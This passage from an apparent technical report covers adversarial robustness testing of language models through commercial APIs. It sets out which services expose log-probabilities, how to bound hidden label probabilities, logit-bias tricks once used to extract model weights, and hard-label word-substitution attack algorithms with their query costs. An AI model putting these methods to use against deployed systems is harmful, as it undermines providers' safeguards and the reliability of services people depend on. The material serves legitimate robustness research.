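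OpenAI's Responses API returned no log-probabilities when developers first used it in 2025, according to another forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* One developer in the thread called OpenAI's log-probabilities flaky and quantized (rounded to fixed levels). This rounding can hide small changes when a probability is close to 1.

A tester who uses log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off to choose perturbations for the same model with reasoning on is in effect using one mode as a surrogate for the other. The two modes may share more weaknesses than DeepSeek V3 and R1 did, but the tester would still have to confirm that each wrong answer also occurs with reasoning on.

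### Does any GPT-6 model return them?

According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI still refuses log-probabilities whenever a model reasons, none of the four returns them. The evidence for that rule is an error message that developers saw on earlier models, so OpenAI could have changed the rule since.

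GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reason at a medium level by default. If users can turn reasoning off, these models might return log-probabilities as GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 does let users turn reasoning off, and OpenAI lists classification as a common use for that setting, so it is a good model to try first. One request to each model would show whether it returns log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities from a reasoning model would also be harder to use. OpenAI doesn't show the reasoning trace, so a tester can't reuse one trace for the original and altered questions, as they could with an open-weight model. The nearest equivalent is to send back the encrypted reasoning from an earlier reply. But from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's service discards that reasoning if the text before it has changed, and a perturbation changes that text.

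### Google

Developers have used Gemini through two services with different rules. One is the Gemini API, which they access with a simple key. The other was Vertex AI, part of Google Cloud, which now offers the models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

Google restricted log-probabilities tightly at first. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports reaching a daily limit on such requests after three calls. Google officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI in July 2025, in a tutorial by Dong that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. The feature can return 1 to 20 alternatives for each token.

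Dong's sample request limited the reply to Positive, Negative and Neutral, but the three probabilities in the output add up to 0.990. Google apparently does not renormalise over the permitted answers, so a tester who wants renormalised values has to calculate them.

In late October 2025, the Gemini API began rejecting requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describe code that worked one day and failed the next, and one of them had found no announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned log-probabilities, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI. Another developer, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, said that access had been intermittent on both services.

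In 2026, Vertex AI also began refusing log-probabilities for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread from April 2026 or earlier. One user added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. That may have been temporary, because in August 2026 J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none on either service. Someone who appears to be a Google employee replied that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

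Google's documentation is less consistent. In December 2025, *Content generation parameters* included a section on log-probabilities, but Google had removed it by July 2026. In September 2026, *Generate content with the Gemini API* still listed the log-probability settings, with 1 to 20 tokens and no restriction by model. A tester who read only that page would expect Gemini 3.6 Flash to return log-probabilities.

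Other ways of calling Gemini also lack log-probabilities. Google's newer Interactions API has no setting for them, as LossFunctionary found when moving code to it (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). A reply said that Google had simplified the interface to return only the model's top output. Google also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but Jiri_Podivin got an unknown-field error when asking for log-probabilities that way (*OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*).

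Google's newest models probably don't return log-probabilities either. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The entries list token limits, interfaces and levels of reasoning, but don't mention log-probabilities. Google had withdrawn the feature from the previous generation, so it would probably have announced its return.

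That leaves Gemini 2.5, which Google is retiring. Google's list of model versions gives the retirement date of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash as "Not before October 16, 2026". In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer cites a Google notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" that month, so some customers may keep it longer. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page on an independent model tracker, lists 1 December 2026 as the Pro model's shutdown date and Gemini 3.8 Flash as its replacement. If that date is right, customers have already had to replace a model that returned log-probabilities with one that does not.

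### Anthropic

Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, for all Claude models this compatibility layer ignores both log-probability settings and always leaves the log-probability field in its replies empty.

The layer ignores most unsupported settings without raising an error, so a script written for GPT-4o may run on Claude and appear to work. If the script replaces missing log-probabilities with 0, the label will seem to have a probability of 1 for every candidate. No substitute will appear to have any effect, and the tester could easily mistake this for robustness.

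Claude also gives the tester less control over its answers. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its answer, and at 0 the model almost always gives its most likely one. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1. If Claude gave B with a probability of 0.80 on the original four-option question, about one reply in five would be something else, so a single wrong answer to an altered question would be weak evidence that the alteration caused it. Each request also returns only one answer, whereas OpenAI's older interface can return up to 128.

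### Hosts of open-weight models

A tester can also rent access to an open-weight model that is too large for their own machines. What the service returns depends on the software it runs. Hugging Face's TGI, a program for serving open-weight models, returns the log-probability of each generated token and, on request, those of the most likely alternatives, according to an answer in the company's forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*. These figures are not enough to recover the raw logits, according to the same answer, but the tester can still compute the margin from them.

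Fireworks hosts open-weight models, and the documentation for LangChain, a widely used library for building on language models, describes a Fireworks setting for the number of top tokens to return at each position. Hosts choose the numerical precision, so two services may return slightly different probabilities for the same model.

### How access has changed

OpenAI used to return log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the reply, which made teacher forcing possible on a closed model. OpenAI ended this around September 2023, so a tester can now get the log-probability of a label's second token only if the model generates the first.

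| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| around September 2023 | OpenAI stops returning log-probabilities for prompt tokens |
| March 2024 | OpenAI changes how token biases, which raise or lower chosen tokens' scores, affect log-probabilities |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without log-probabilities |
| July 2025 | Google introduces log-probabilities on Vertex AI |
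| October 2025 | the Gemini API stops returning them for Gemini 2.5 |
| by April 2026 | Vertex AI stops returning them for Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews |
| by May 2026 | developers report partial support on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's announced shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |

The shutdowns affect past research as well as future tests, because nobody can rerun an experiment that used the probabilities of a model its provider has switched off. The same October date applied to GPT-4.1 nano and the first version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, but that matters less here because neither appears to have returned log-probabilities.

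Access has also changed overnight, so a tester should check it on the day of the test. With only a few requests, the tester can ask an easy multiple-choice question, request the top five tokens, and confirm that the reply contains five and that their probabilities add up to no more than 1. Neither OpenAI nor Google guarantees identical results for repeated requests, so the tester can also send the same request several times to see how much the probabilities vary.

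### What the tester can read

In the four-option question, B has a probability of 0.80, with another 0.03 on " B" and 0.01 on "b". The arrangements above give the tester very different views of it:

| What the service returns | What the tester sees | Can a search compare candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| top 20 tokens | B 0.80, C 0.08, A 0.05, " B" 0.03, D 0.02, "b" 0.01 and others | yes, by label probability or margin |
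| most likely answer and its log-probability | B 0.80 | yes, while the answer is still B |
| most likely answer only | B | no |
| one sampled answer | usually B | only by repeating each request many times |

The access in the second row, one log-probability per request, is enough for this search. In the worked example, the first three substitutes all leave the answer at B, so the service returns −0.301, −0.494 and −0.248, and the search picks substitute 2, as it would with the full list. At the next word, the service returns C with a log-probability of −0.777, and the search stops because the answer is wrong. The partial support that developers found on GPT-5.2 could therefore still guide an attack on a model with reasoning turned off. At temperatures above 0, the model sometimes samples a less likely letter, and the reply omits B's log-probability. The tester can avoid this by setting the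 temperature to 0, which worked in the developer's test, or by also requesting one top token, which returns the most likely token even when the model samples another.

The method fails when a search needs the probabilities of the other answers. The tester can't compute the margin, and so can't tell when C is close to overtaking B. TextFooler's ranking has a similar problem when deleting a word changes the answer, because its formula uses the probabilities of both the old answer and the new one. And if a rewording makes the model begin its reply with "The", the service returns the probability of "The" but not that of B.

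## What can be learned when only the top tokens are returned?

Suppose a rewording of the four-option question makes the model begin its reply with "The", with probability 0.62. If the service returns only that token, the tester can't see the probability of label B, but knows it is at most 0.38. Returning more tokens lowers this limit quickly, so the tester can often tell how unlikely the label has become without seeing it. Whether that is enough depends mostly on whether the attack is targeted.

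### The ceiling on a missing label

A token outside the list can't be more likely than the last token in it, or it would have taken that place. All the missing tokens together also have to share the probability that the listed ones leave over. If $p_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge p_{(k)}$ are the listed probabilities, a missing label $y$ therefore satisfies

$$0 < P(y \mid x) \le \min\Big(p_{(k)},\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}\Big)$$

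Suppose the service returns five tokens, with probabilities 0.62, 0.20, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02, and the label is not among them. All other tokens share the remaining 0.03. The label's probability is at most 0.02, because otherwise it would have displaced the fifth token, so its log-probability is at most −3.912. Its probability could also be almost zero, because other tokens may hold nearly all of the 0.03.

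The table shows the ceiling for shorter and longer lists from the same model. The last row assumes that the next 15 tokens have a total probability of 0.022 and that the last of them has a probability of 0.0004.

| Tokens listed | Last listed probability | Left over | Most the missing label can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
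| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

A token missing from the list can be no more probable than the last listed token, and no more probable than the leftover, which is the total probability of all unlisted tokens. With one listed token, the leftover is the tighter limit whenever that token has more than half the probability. With 20, the last token's probability is almost always the tighter limit, because thousands of missing tokens share the leftover.

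Researchers who compare models with survey respondents have used this ceiling to fill in missing answer options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gives a missing option the smaller of the two numbers and describes the result as an upper bound. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* applies the same rule to lists of 20 tokens. The rule makes a missing option look as likely as it could be, which is harmless when the ceiling is 0.0004 but misleading when it is 0.38. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), which had OpenAI models answer with numbers from 0 to 100, avoids the guess by putting all the probability outside the listed numbers into a separate category.

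If two options are missing from the five-token list, each can have a probability of up to 0.02, but together they can't have more than 0.03. Assigning 0.02 to both would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

The probability left for unlisted tokens can be calculated only because log-probabilities are normalised. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a service that returns raw logits for the top tokens, measuring how much probability two distributions could place differently while matching the same list. With log-probabilities, this is normally the leftover probability, which averaged 0.176 for 20 tokens on a small Qwen model trained for maths. With raw logits, each of the roughly 152,000 missing tokens could be almost as likely as the last listed one, and the figure rose to 0.908.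 The prompts were not multiple-choice questions, and a prompt that asks for a single letter probably leaves much less than 0.176.

Rounding can also make the leftover probability unreliable. If the service rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, a top token shown as 0.00 may have any probability from 0.995 upwards, so the leftover could be anything up to 0.005. The same rounding changes the last listed probability by at most about half a percent of its own value. When the top token is nearly certain, the tester should therefore rely on the last listed probability alone.

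### Why untargeted attacks lose little

In an untargeted attack, the label starts as the most likely token. To push it out of a list of $k$ tokens, $k$ other tokens must each become more likely than the label. That is impossible while the label has more than $1/(k+1)$ of the probability:

- a list of one always includes a label above 0.50
- a list of five always includes a label above 0.167
- a list of 20 always includes a label above 0.048

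When only the top token is returned, the label is no longer visible once another token becomes more likely. The model's answer changes at the same point, unless the new token is another spelling of the label or an opening word such as "The". When the top five or 20 tokens are returned, the label is usually still among them after the answer has changed.

If a system samples its answers, the attacker may want to keep lowering the label probability after that point. The upper bound is then nearly as useful as the exact probability. If B is missing from the five-token list above, the model starts its reply with something other than "B" at least 98% of the time, and knowing whether the true figure is 98% or 99.9% would rarely change which perturbation the attacker keeps.

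A short list hides the other answers. In the earlier example, one rewording leaves B at 0.50, and another leaves B at 0.52 and C at 0.42. A search with a list of one keeps the first because B is lower. A list of five also returns C, so the tester can see that the second rewording almost changed the answer. Its margin is 0.21, against about 1.10 for the first.

Even a single returned token gives a minimum for the margin. If B has probability 0.61, no rival can have more than 0.39, so the margin is at least log(0.61/0.39), or 0.45. This minimum is the log-odds from the earlier section, so a tester can always calculate it from a single log-probability. A minimum above zero guarantees that the answer is unchanged.

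The ceiling also lets a tester recover most of TextFooler's word ranking. When deleting a word changes the answer, TextFooler's formula needs the probabilities of both the old and the new answer, before and after the deletion. Suppose a language model answers "Positive" with probability 0.99 for "Perfect performance by the actor" and "Negative" with probability 0.70 once "Perfect" is deleted. If only the top token is returned, the tester sees just those two numbers. But "Negative" had at most 0.01 before the deletion and "Positive" has at most 0.30 after it, so the importance of "Perfect" lies between 1.38 and 1.69. A word whose deletion leaves the answer at "Positive" can't score more than 0.99, so "Perfect" ranks above all such words. The tester can't always tell which of two answer-changing words matters more, but either is a good word to replace first.

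### A wrong answer chosen in advance

A targeted attack has to raise the probability of a chosen answer, which may start far down the ranking. Suppose the four-option question has a fifth option, E, with a probability of 0.001. The five most likely tokens are still B (0.80), C (0.08), A (0.05), " B" (0.03) and D (0.02). Together they leave 0.02 for all other tokens, so the top five show only that E's probability is at most 0.02, twenty times its real value. Even a list of 20 could omit E, because up to 18 tokens outside the top five could be more likely than it.

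Now suppose the tester tries three rewordings and has no better score for E than its ceiling:

| Text | E's real probability | Ceiling from 5 tokens | Ceiling from 1 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| rewording 1 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0.26 |
| rewording 2 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| rewording 3 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.21 |

Rewording 2 makes E eight times as likely, and a list of the top 20 tokens would show it. When only the top five are returned, rewording 2 gets the same upper bound as the original and as rewording 1, even though rewording 1 makes E less likely. The score is therefore the same whether or not the search has made progress, and a greedy search that keeps only measured improvements discards rewording 2.

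The ceiling can also change when E does not. Rewording 3 leaves E unchanged but raises the ceiling, because it raises D, the last token in the list, from 0.020 to 0.024. When only one token is returned, the ceiling is the probability left over after B. Rewording 1 then looks best because it lowers B to 0.74, but the probability B lost went to C. A tester who uses the ceiling as the score in a targeted attack is therefore choosing rewordings by their effect on some other token.

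The score stays flat until the chosen answer enters the list. In the example, E's probability must rise twentyfold to overtake the fifth token. One swapped word rarely achieves that, and several swaps that each double E's probability would all appear to have no effect until the last one.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that identical requests can return different sets of 20 tokens, because tokens near the cut-off drop in and out. The sets overlap heavily, so many repeated requests together produce far fewer than 40 different tokens. But an answer near the cut-off may appear for one candidate and not the next, even if the two don't really differ. If the tester's software records a missing answer as −100, its disappearance looks like an enormous effect. Recording the ceiling instead keeps the jump small.

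Several methods estimate the missing probabilities from the returned ones. *Glimpse* (2024), which detects machine-written text, typically uses the top three probabilities at each position to predict those at every lower rank. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a line to the top logits, because logits fall roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their rank. With the top 500 logits known exactly, the estimated distribution was very close to the true one, but the fit worsened as the list became shorter. Neither method helps with E, because they estimate the probability at each rank but not which token has that rank.

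Knowing which open-weight model a closed model was trained from gives slightly more information about the hidden logits. Nie and colleagues calculated that, with raw logits, the uncertainty would fall from 0.908 to 0.492 if one assumed that further training had raised no hidden logit by more than 1. That assumption was false for their own model, whose largest changes were typically above 4. Even a limit of 5 was too low at 21% of positions.

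The alternative is to begin where the chosen answer is already in the list. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this for an image classifier. They started from a picture of the chosen class and moved it step by step towards the original picture, checking that the class stayed in the list. These are the results for targeted attacks:

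| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| all probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| the top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| the top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Cutting the list to one entry made the attack need about four times as many queries, and removing the probability as well multiplied that number by another 54. The last row is less certain because it comes from 100 images instead of 1,000. The same approach probably works less smoothly on questions, because an image can change gradually into another while a text has to change a word at a time.

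An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can choose a target from the returned list. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that lowers the score of the current label until it leaves the list, then picks a label still in the list and raises its score. Because the target's score is visible from the start, the attack never has to search without that feedback.

### Labels with several forms or several tokens

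A short list of top tokens may include only some of the written forms of a label, so it may give only a range for the label's probability. For the original question, all the written forms of the label B have a total probability of 0.84. The top five tokens include "B" and " B", which total 0.83, and all the tokens outside the list total 0.02, so the probability of the label lies between 0.83 and 0.85. If only the top token is returned, the range is 0.80 to 1.00.

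A range that wide can produce false progress. Suppose "B" starts at 0.80 and a perturbation only shifts probability between forms, so that "B" now has 0.35 and " B" has 0.45. If only the top token is returned, the tester sees " B" at 0.45. A search that records 0.45 as the new label probability keeps this change as its best so far, although the total is still 0.80. With five tokens, both forms are in the list and the tester can add them.

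Extra forms of an answer also use up places in the list, as do tokens that aren't answers. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) describes an attempt to calculate a model's average estimate from its five most likely tokens, which was invalid because some of the tokens weren't numbers. A list often contains fewer useful answers than its documented length, perhaps only two or three out of five.

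A longer list helps less when a label has several tokens. Suppose the two tokens of the label "entailment" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.95, and the model writes "neutral", which has a probability of 0.40. The list at the first position includes the 0.30, but the service never returns the 0.95 because the model did not write the first token of "entailment". The tester therefore knows only that the label's probability is at most 0.30, whether the list has five tokens or 20.

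The tester learns more about a label that starts with the same token as the model's reply. Suppose the possible answers are "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", each two tokens long, and the model writes "strongly agree". If "strongly" has probability 0.90, and the list at the second position gives "agree" 0.70 and "disagree" 0.25, then "strongly disagree" has probability 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. If only the top token is returned at each position, the tester knows only that "disagree" has at most 0.30, so "strongly disagree" has at most 0.27.

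Two labels that begin with the same token can't be told apart at the first position, however many top tokens are returned. Whether labels share a first token depends on the model and the prompt. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) checked seven models on nine versions of a prompt. For six of the models, the answer options began with different tokens in every version. For Phi-3, they shared a first token in six versions and differed only in the three that added an answer stem, a phrase leading into the answer.

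Here is what lists of different lengths give for these cases:

| Quantity | Real value | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B", the token an untargeted attack lowers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C, its strongest rival | 0.08 | at most 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| E, the target of a targeted attack | 0.001 | at most 0.20 | at most 0.02 | 0.001 |
| "B", " B" and "b" together | 0.84 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.84 |
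| "entailment", when the model writes "neutral" | 0.285 | at most 0.40 | at most 0.30 | at most 0.30 |

Returning the top five tokens instead of only the top one helps in every row except the first, where one is enough. Increasing the number from five to 20 matters most for the targeted attack.

### Token biases and the March 2024 change

The length of the list used to matter less on OpenAI's models, because users could add a bias to the logit of any token. A large bias lifted a hidden token into the list, and the user could then subtract the bias's effect to recover the token's original log-probability. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that the bias still affects which token the model writes but no longer affects the returned log-probabilities, according to a developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*.

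The change followed research by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*), who used such hidden scores to reconstruct the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then altered their interfaces. A reply in another forum thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, gives the same reason for the change.

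The change also took a useful method away from testers. The developer who reported it had been using biases to fill the list with the permitted answers, which kept out words like "The". Around the same date, the maximum length of the list rose from five tokens to 20, as a developer noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. For a multiple-choice question with a few options, the longer list probably makes up for most of the loss.

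Later estimates suggest that recovering hidden scores remained possible in principle but became much more expensive. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full set of probabilities for one prompt takes about 25,000 requests if the log-probabilities reflect the bias and 800,000 if the service returns no log-probabilities. They thought OpenAI was relying on that expense for protection. Carlini and colleagues measured a quarter of a request per token with log-probabilities and between 3.7 and 10 without. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, note that the number of requests for one hidden token grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so each further decimal place adds about the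 same number of requests.

A tester needs the log-probability of only one label for each candidate. Recovering a value missing from the returned list takes around ten requests, so a ranked search over a 20-word sentence would go from 121 requests to about 1,200 if the label were always missing. Most untargeted attacks would not need these extra requests, because the label is already in the list.

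## How well can repeated answers replace a hidden probability?

Claude, the Gemini 3 models and OpenAI's models with reasoning turned on appear to return answers without log-probabilities. A tester can still estimate the label probability by asking one of them the same question many times and counting the correct answers. Alternatively, the tester can run a hard-label search, which uses only whether each answer is wrong.

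### Counting correct answers

If a model gives the label with probability $p$, the share of correct answers among $n$ independent replies estimates $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the label B at 0.80, 100 replies give a standard error of 0.04, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.72 and 0.88. A search compares candidates, and both estimates in a comparison are noisy. For the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ to equal two standard errors, the tester needs

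$$n = \frac{4\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

replies for each candidate. Telling 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 350, where soft-label access takes one query.

| Comparison | Label probabilities | Replies per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| original question and substitute 2 | 0.80 and 0.61 | 45 |
| substitutes 1 and 2 | 0.74 and 0.61 | 102 |
| a drop of 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.85 | 348 |
| original question and substitute 3 | 0.80 and 0.78 | 3,316 |
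| a drop near certainty | 0.9999 and 0.999 | about 5,400 |

If the true gap is 0.05, 348 replies per candidate produce a measured gap of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Reaching that threshold four times out of five takes about 700 replies per candidate. The ranked search over a 20-word sentence takes up to 121 queries with soft-label access. At 350 replies in place of each query, it could take more than 42,000 replies, and with Claude each reply would require a separate request.

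Picking the best of many candidates by their estimated probabilities biases the winner's estimate. If 40 substitutes all leave the label's probability at 0.90 and the tester collects 350 replies for each, the lowest of the 40 estimates will typically be about 0.865, which looks like a drop of 0.035 that doesn't exist. Re-estimating the winner from fresh replies removes this bias. The tester can also save replies by asking a few times about every candidate, dropping the ones that look worst, and using the remaining queries on the others.

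One advantage of counting answers over reading a short list of top tokens is that counting scores the whole reply. "B", " B" and "b" all count as the label, and so does a reply that begins with "The" and goes on to choose B. Labels of several tokens need no special treatment.

With reasoning models, counting answers takes only slightly more runs than reading the label probability after each trace, because most of the noise comes from the traces, which the tester has to sample either way. In the earlier example, the probability of B was 0.99 after seven of ten reasoning traces and 0.01 after the other three. By the formulas above, counting needs only about 5% more runs in that case.

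Counting replies is an unreliable way to detect changes in a label probability close to 1. If the probability is 0.9999, a thousand replies will contain no error about 90% of the time. If a perturbation lowers it to 0.999, which makes errors ten times as frequent, a thousand replies will still contain no error about 37% of the time. After a thousand correct replies, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the label probability is above about 0.997.

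### Why the temperature can't be zero

Counting works because the model sometimes samples a less likely answer. At temperature $T$, it samples token $t$ with probability

$$P_T(t) = \frac{P(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} P(v)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, replies are sampled from the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely still. At 0.1, a token that was twice as likely as its rival becomes 1,024 times as likely. At 0, the four-option question produces B in nearly all of 350 replies, whether B has a probability of 0.80, 0.74 or 0.61. The count changes only when another answer becomes more likely than B, and a single reply would have shown that.

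Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect and can make rare errors easier to count, if the service permits them. With only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 turns label probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 into 0.990 and 0.969. Telling the two apart then takes about 370 replies instead of 5,400. But a language model can also write many other tokens. If the remaining 0.0001 is spread evenly over 1,000 unlikely tokens, a temperature of 2 makes about a quarter of the replies begin with one of them, and these errors are little help in identifying which wrong answer is close.

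### Searching back from a wrong answer

A hard-label search usually starts from a text that the model already gets wrong. If the model answers C, the tester can restore one original word and ask again. If the answer is still C, the question didn't need that change. The aim is the altered text $x'$ that is most similar to the original $x$ while the answer stays wrong:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \text{sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y$$

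Here $f(x')$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the label. As with TextFooler's filters, measuring the similarity uses no queries.

According to *HQA-Attack* (2024), the first such attack on text was HLGA, which other papers call HLBB. It keeps a population of altered texts and improves them with a genetic algorithm. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, objected that a whole population uses too many queries, and they start from a single text. They replace words with random synonyms until the answer is wrong, then describe the alteration with word vectors. Row $p_i$ of a matrix $P$ holds the vector of the substitute for word $i$ minus the vector of the original word, so it is zero where the word is unchanged. The attack tries to minimise

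$$L(P) = -\lambda_1\, \text{sim}(x, x') + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} \lVert p_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_{i} |\gamma_i|$$

while the answer stays wrong. The second term penalises substitutes that are far from the original word. In the third, $\gamma_i$ is the magnitude of row $i$, and the penalty pushes small rows to exactly zero, which restores the original word. The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the weight of each term, and Ye and colleagues used 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

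In each round, TextHoaxer does the following:

1. It adds a small random change to the matrix and finds the real synonym nearest to each resulting vector.
2. It puts these synonyms into the original text, largest change first, until the model's answer is wrong.
3. If the new text is more similar to the original than the current one, it moves the matrix in the direction of the random change. If it is less similar, it moves the matrix the other way.
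4. It shrinks the magnitudes, and keeps the most similar text so far that still gets a wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues call TextHoaxer a gradient method, but its gradient estimates how the similarity score changes. It uses the model under test only to check that the answer is still wrong. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in short film reviews, compared with 14.5% for the genetic algorithm.

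*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same random start but drops the matrix and only swaps words. It first removes changes it doesn't need. Suppose the start altered six words of the four-option question and the model answers C. The attack restores each original word on its own, which takes six queries, and four of these restorations leave the answer wrong. It ranks the four by how similar they make the text to the original, then restores them one after another. If the fourth brings back the answer B, the attack leaves that word changed, and three altered words remain after ten queries.

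For each remaining word, SSPAttack then looks for a synonym closer to the original. It tries five random synonyms and, among those that keep the answer wrong, picks the one most similar to the original word as the anchor. It then considers only synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, since these are more likely to keep the answer wrong. It tries them in order, starting with the most similar to the original word, and keeps the first one that leaves the answer wrong. The two stages repeat until the attack stops finding better texts.

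Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on Google's and Alibaba's commercial text-analysis services, using 100 film reviews of at least 20 words and 750 queries per review. SSPAttack's altered reviews were more similar to the originals than the other attack's were (80.3% versus 74.8% on Google's service, and 84.1% versus 77.7% on Alibaba's). SSPAttack also changed slightly fewer words (7.7% versus 8.1% on Google's, and 6.1% versus 6.3% on Alibaba's).

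### What the success rates measure

These attacks have the same success rate because it depends only on the random start, which they share. Random synonyms lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0% on short film reviews and from 90.3% to 0.1% on the longer IMDB reviews. The later steps improve the text without producing more wrong answers.

This explains a surprising comparison in *LBA*, which tested hard-label attacks and TextFooler, which could read the probabilities, against BERT with equal query budgets. LBA's own attack refines the random start. It proposes changes at random, records which positions appear most often in texts that get a wrong answer, and uses most of its queries on the proposals that look promising.

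| Dataset and budget | TextFooler: success | Words changed | Hard-label attacks: success | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, four older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short film reviews, 50 queries | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6–31.0% |
| short film reviews, 150 queries | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4–24.1% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1–22.9% |
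| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8–18.8% |

The attacks without probabilities succeeded more often than TextFooler at every budget, and with larger budgets LBA also changed fewer words. *TextHacker* matched or beat two population-based attacks that used the scores, with 2,000 queries each. But TextFooler changes one word at a time and rejects sentences that drift too far in meaning, while a random start can change many words at once. The word-change figures also cover only successful attacks, which for TextFooler at small budgets are probably those on the easiest texts.

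TextHoaxer succeeds far less often when the number of changed words is limited. At 100 queries on short film reviews, its success rate against BERT is 93.6% in the LBA tests, which have no such limit. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports 27.0%, counting only attacks that changed less than 10% of the words. The two groups may have used different BERT classifiers, but that can hardly explain a gap of 67 points.

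Many of the successes without the 10% limit may not be real classifier errors, because the edits can change a review's sentiment. GPT-4o gave the original label to between 60.6% and 66.2% of the short reviews altered by the hard-label attacks, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Ten volunteers agreed with the original label 62.8% to 70.4% of the time. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, TextHoaxer replaced "intense" with "ponderous" in a description of a film, and the classifier's switch from positive to negative is hard to call a mistake. With the 10% limit, Zhu and colleagues' judges gave the original label to 76.7% of altered reviews and 81.2% of unaltered ones, a much smaller difference.

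Hard-label search also assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. The LBA tests used a temperature of 0.1 for their two open language models, a setting the newer Claude models would reject. If B has a probability of 0.80 on the original question, ten random alterations that have no effect would produce at least one wrong answer 89% of the time. The search would take the altered text that got the wrong answer as its starting point and report a success. Asking 15 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of a false success from 20% to about 0.4% per alteration, but uses 15 times as many queries.

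### Finding the words that matter

Starting from the original text keeps the changes small, but the attacker then needs to know which words to change. TextFooler's method of ranking words by deleting each one doesn't work without probabilities, because deleting a single word rarely changes the answer.

LimeAttack masks several words at once, so that the answer changes more often. It makes as many masked copies of the text as there are words, hiding a random selection in each, and asks the model to label them all. It then fits a linear model that predicts from the words still visible whether the model keeps its answer:

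$$g(x') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \, I(w_i \text{ is visible in } x')$$

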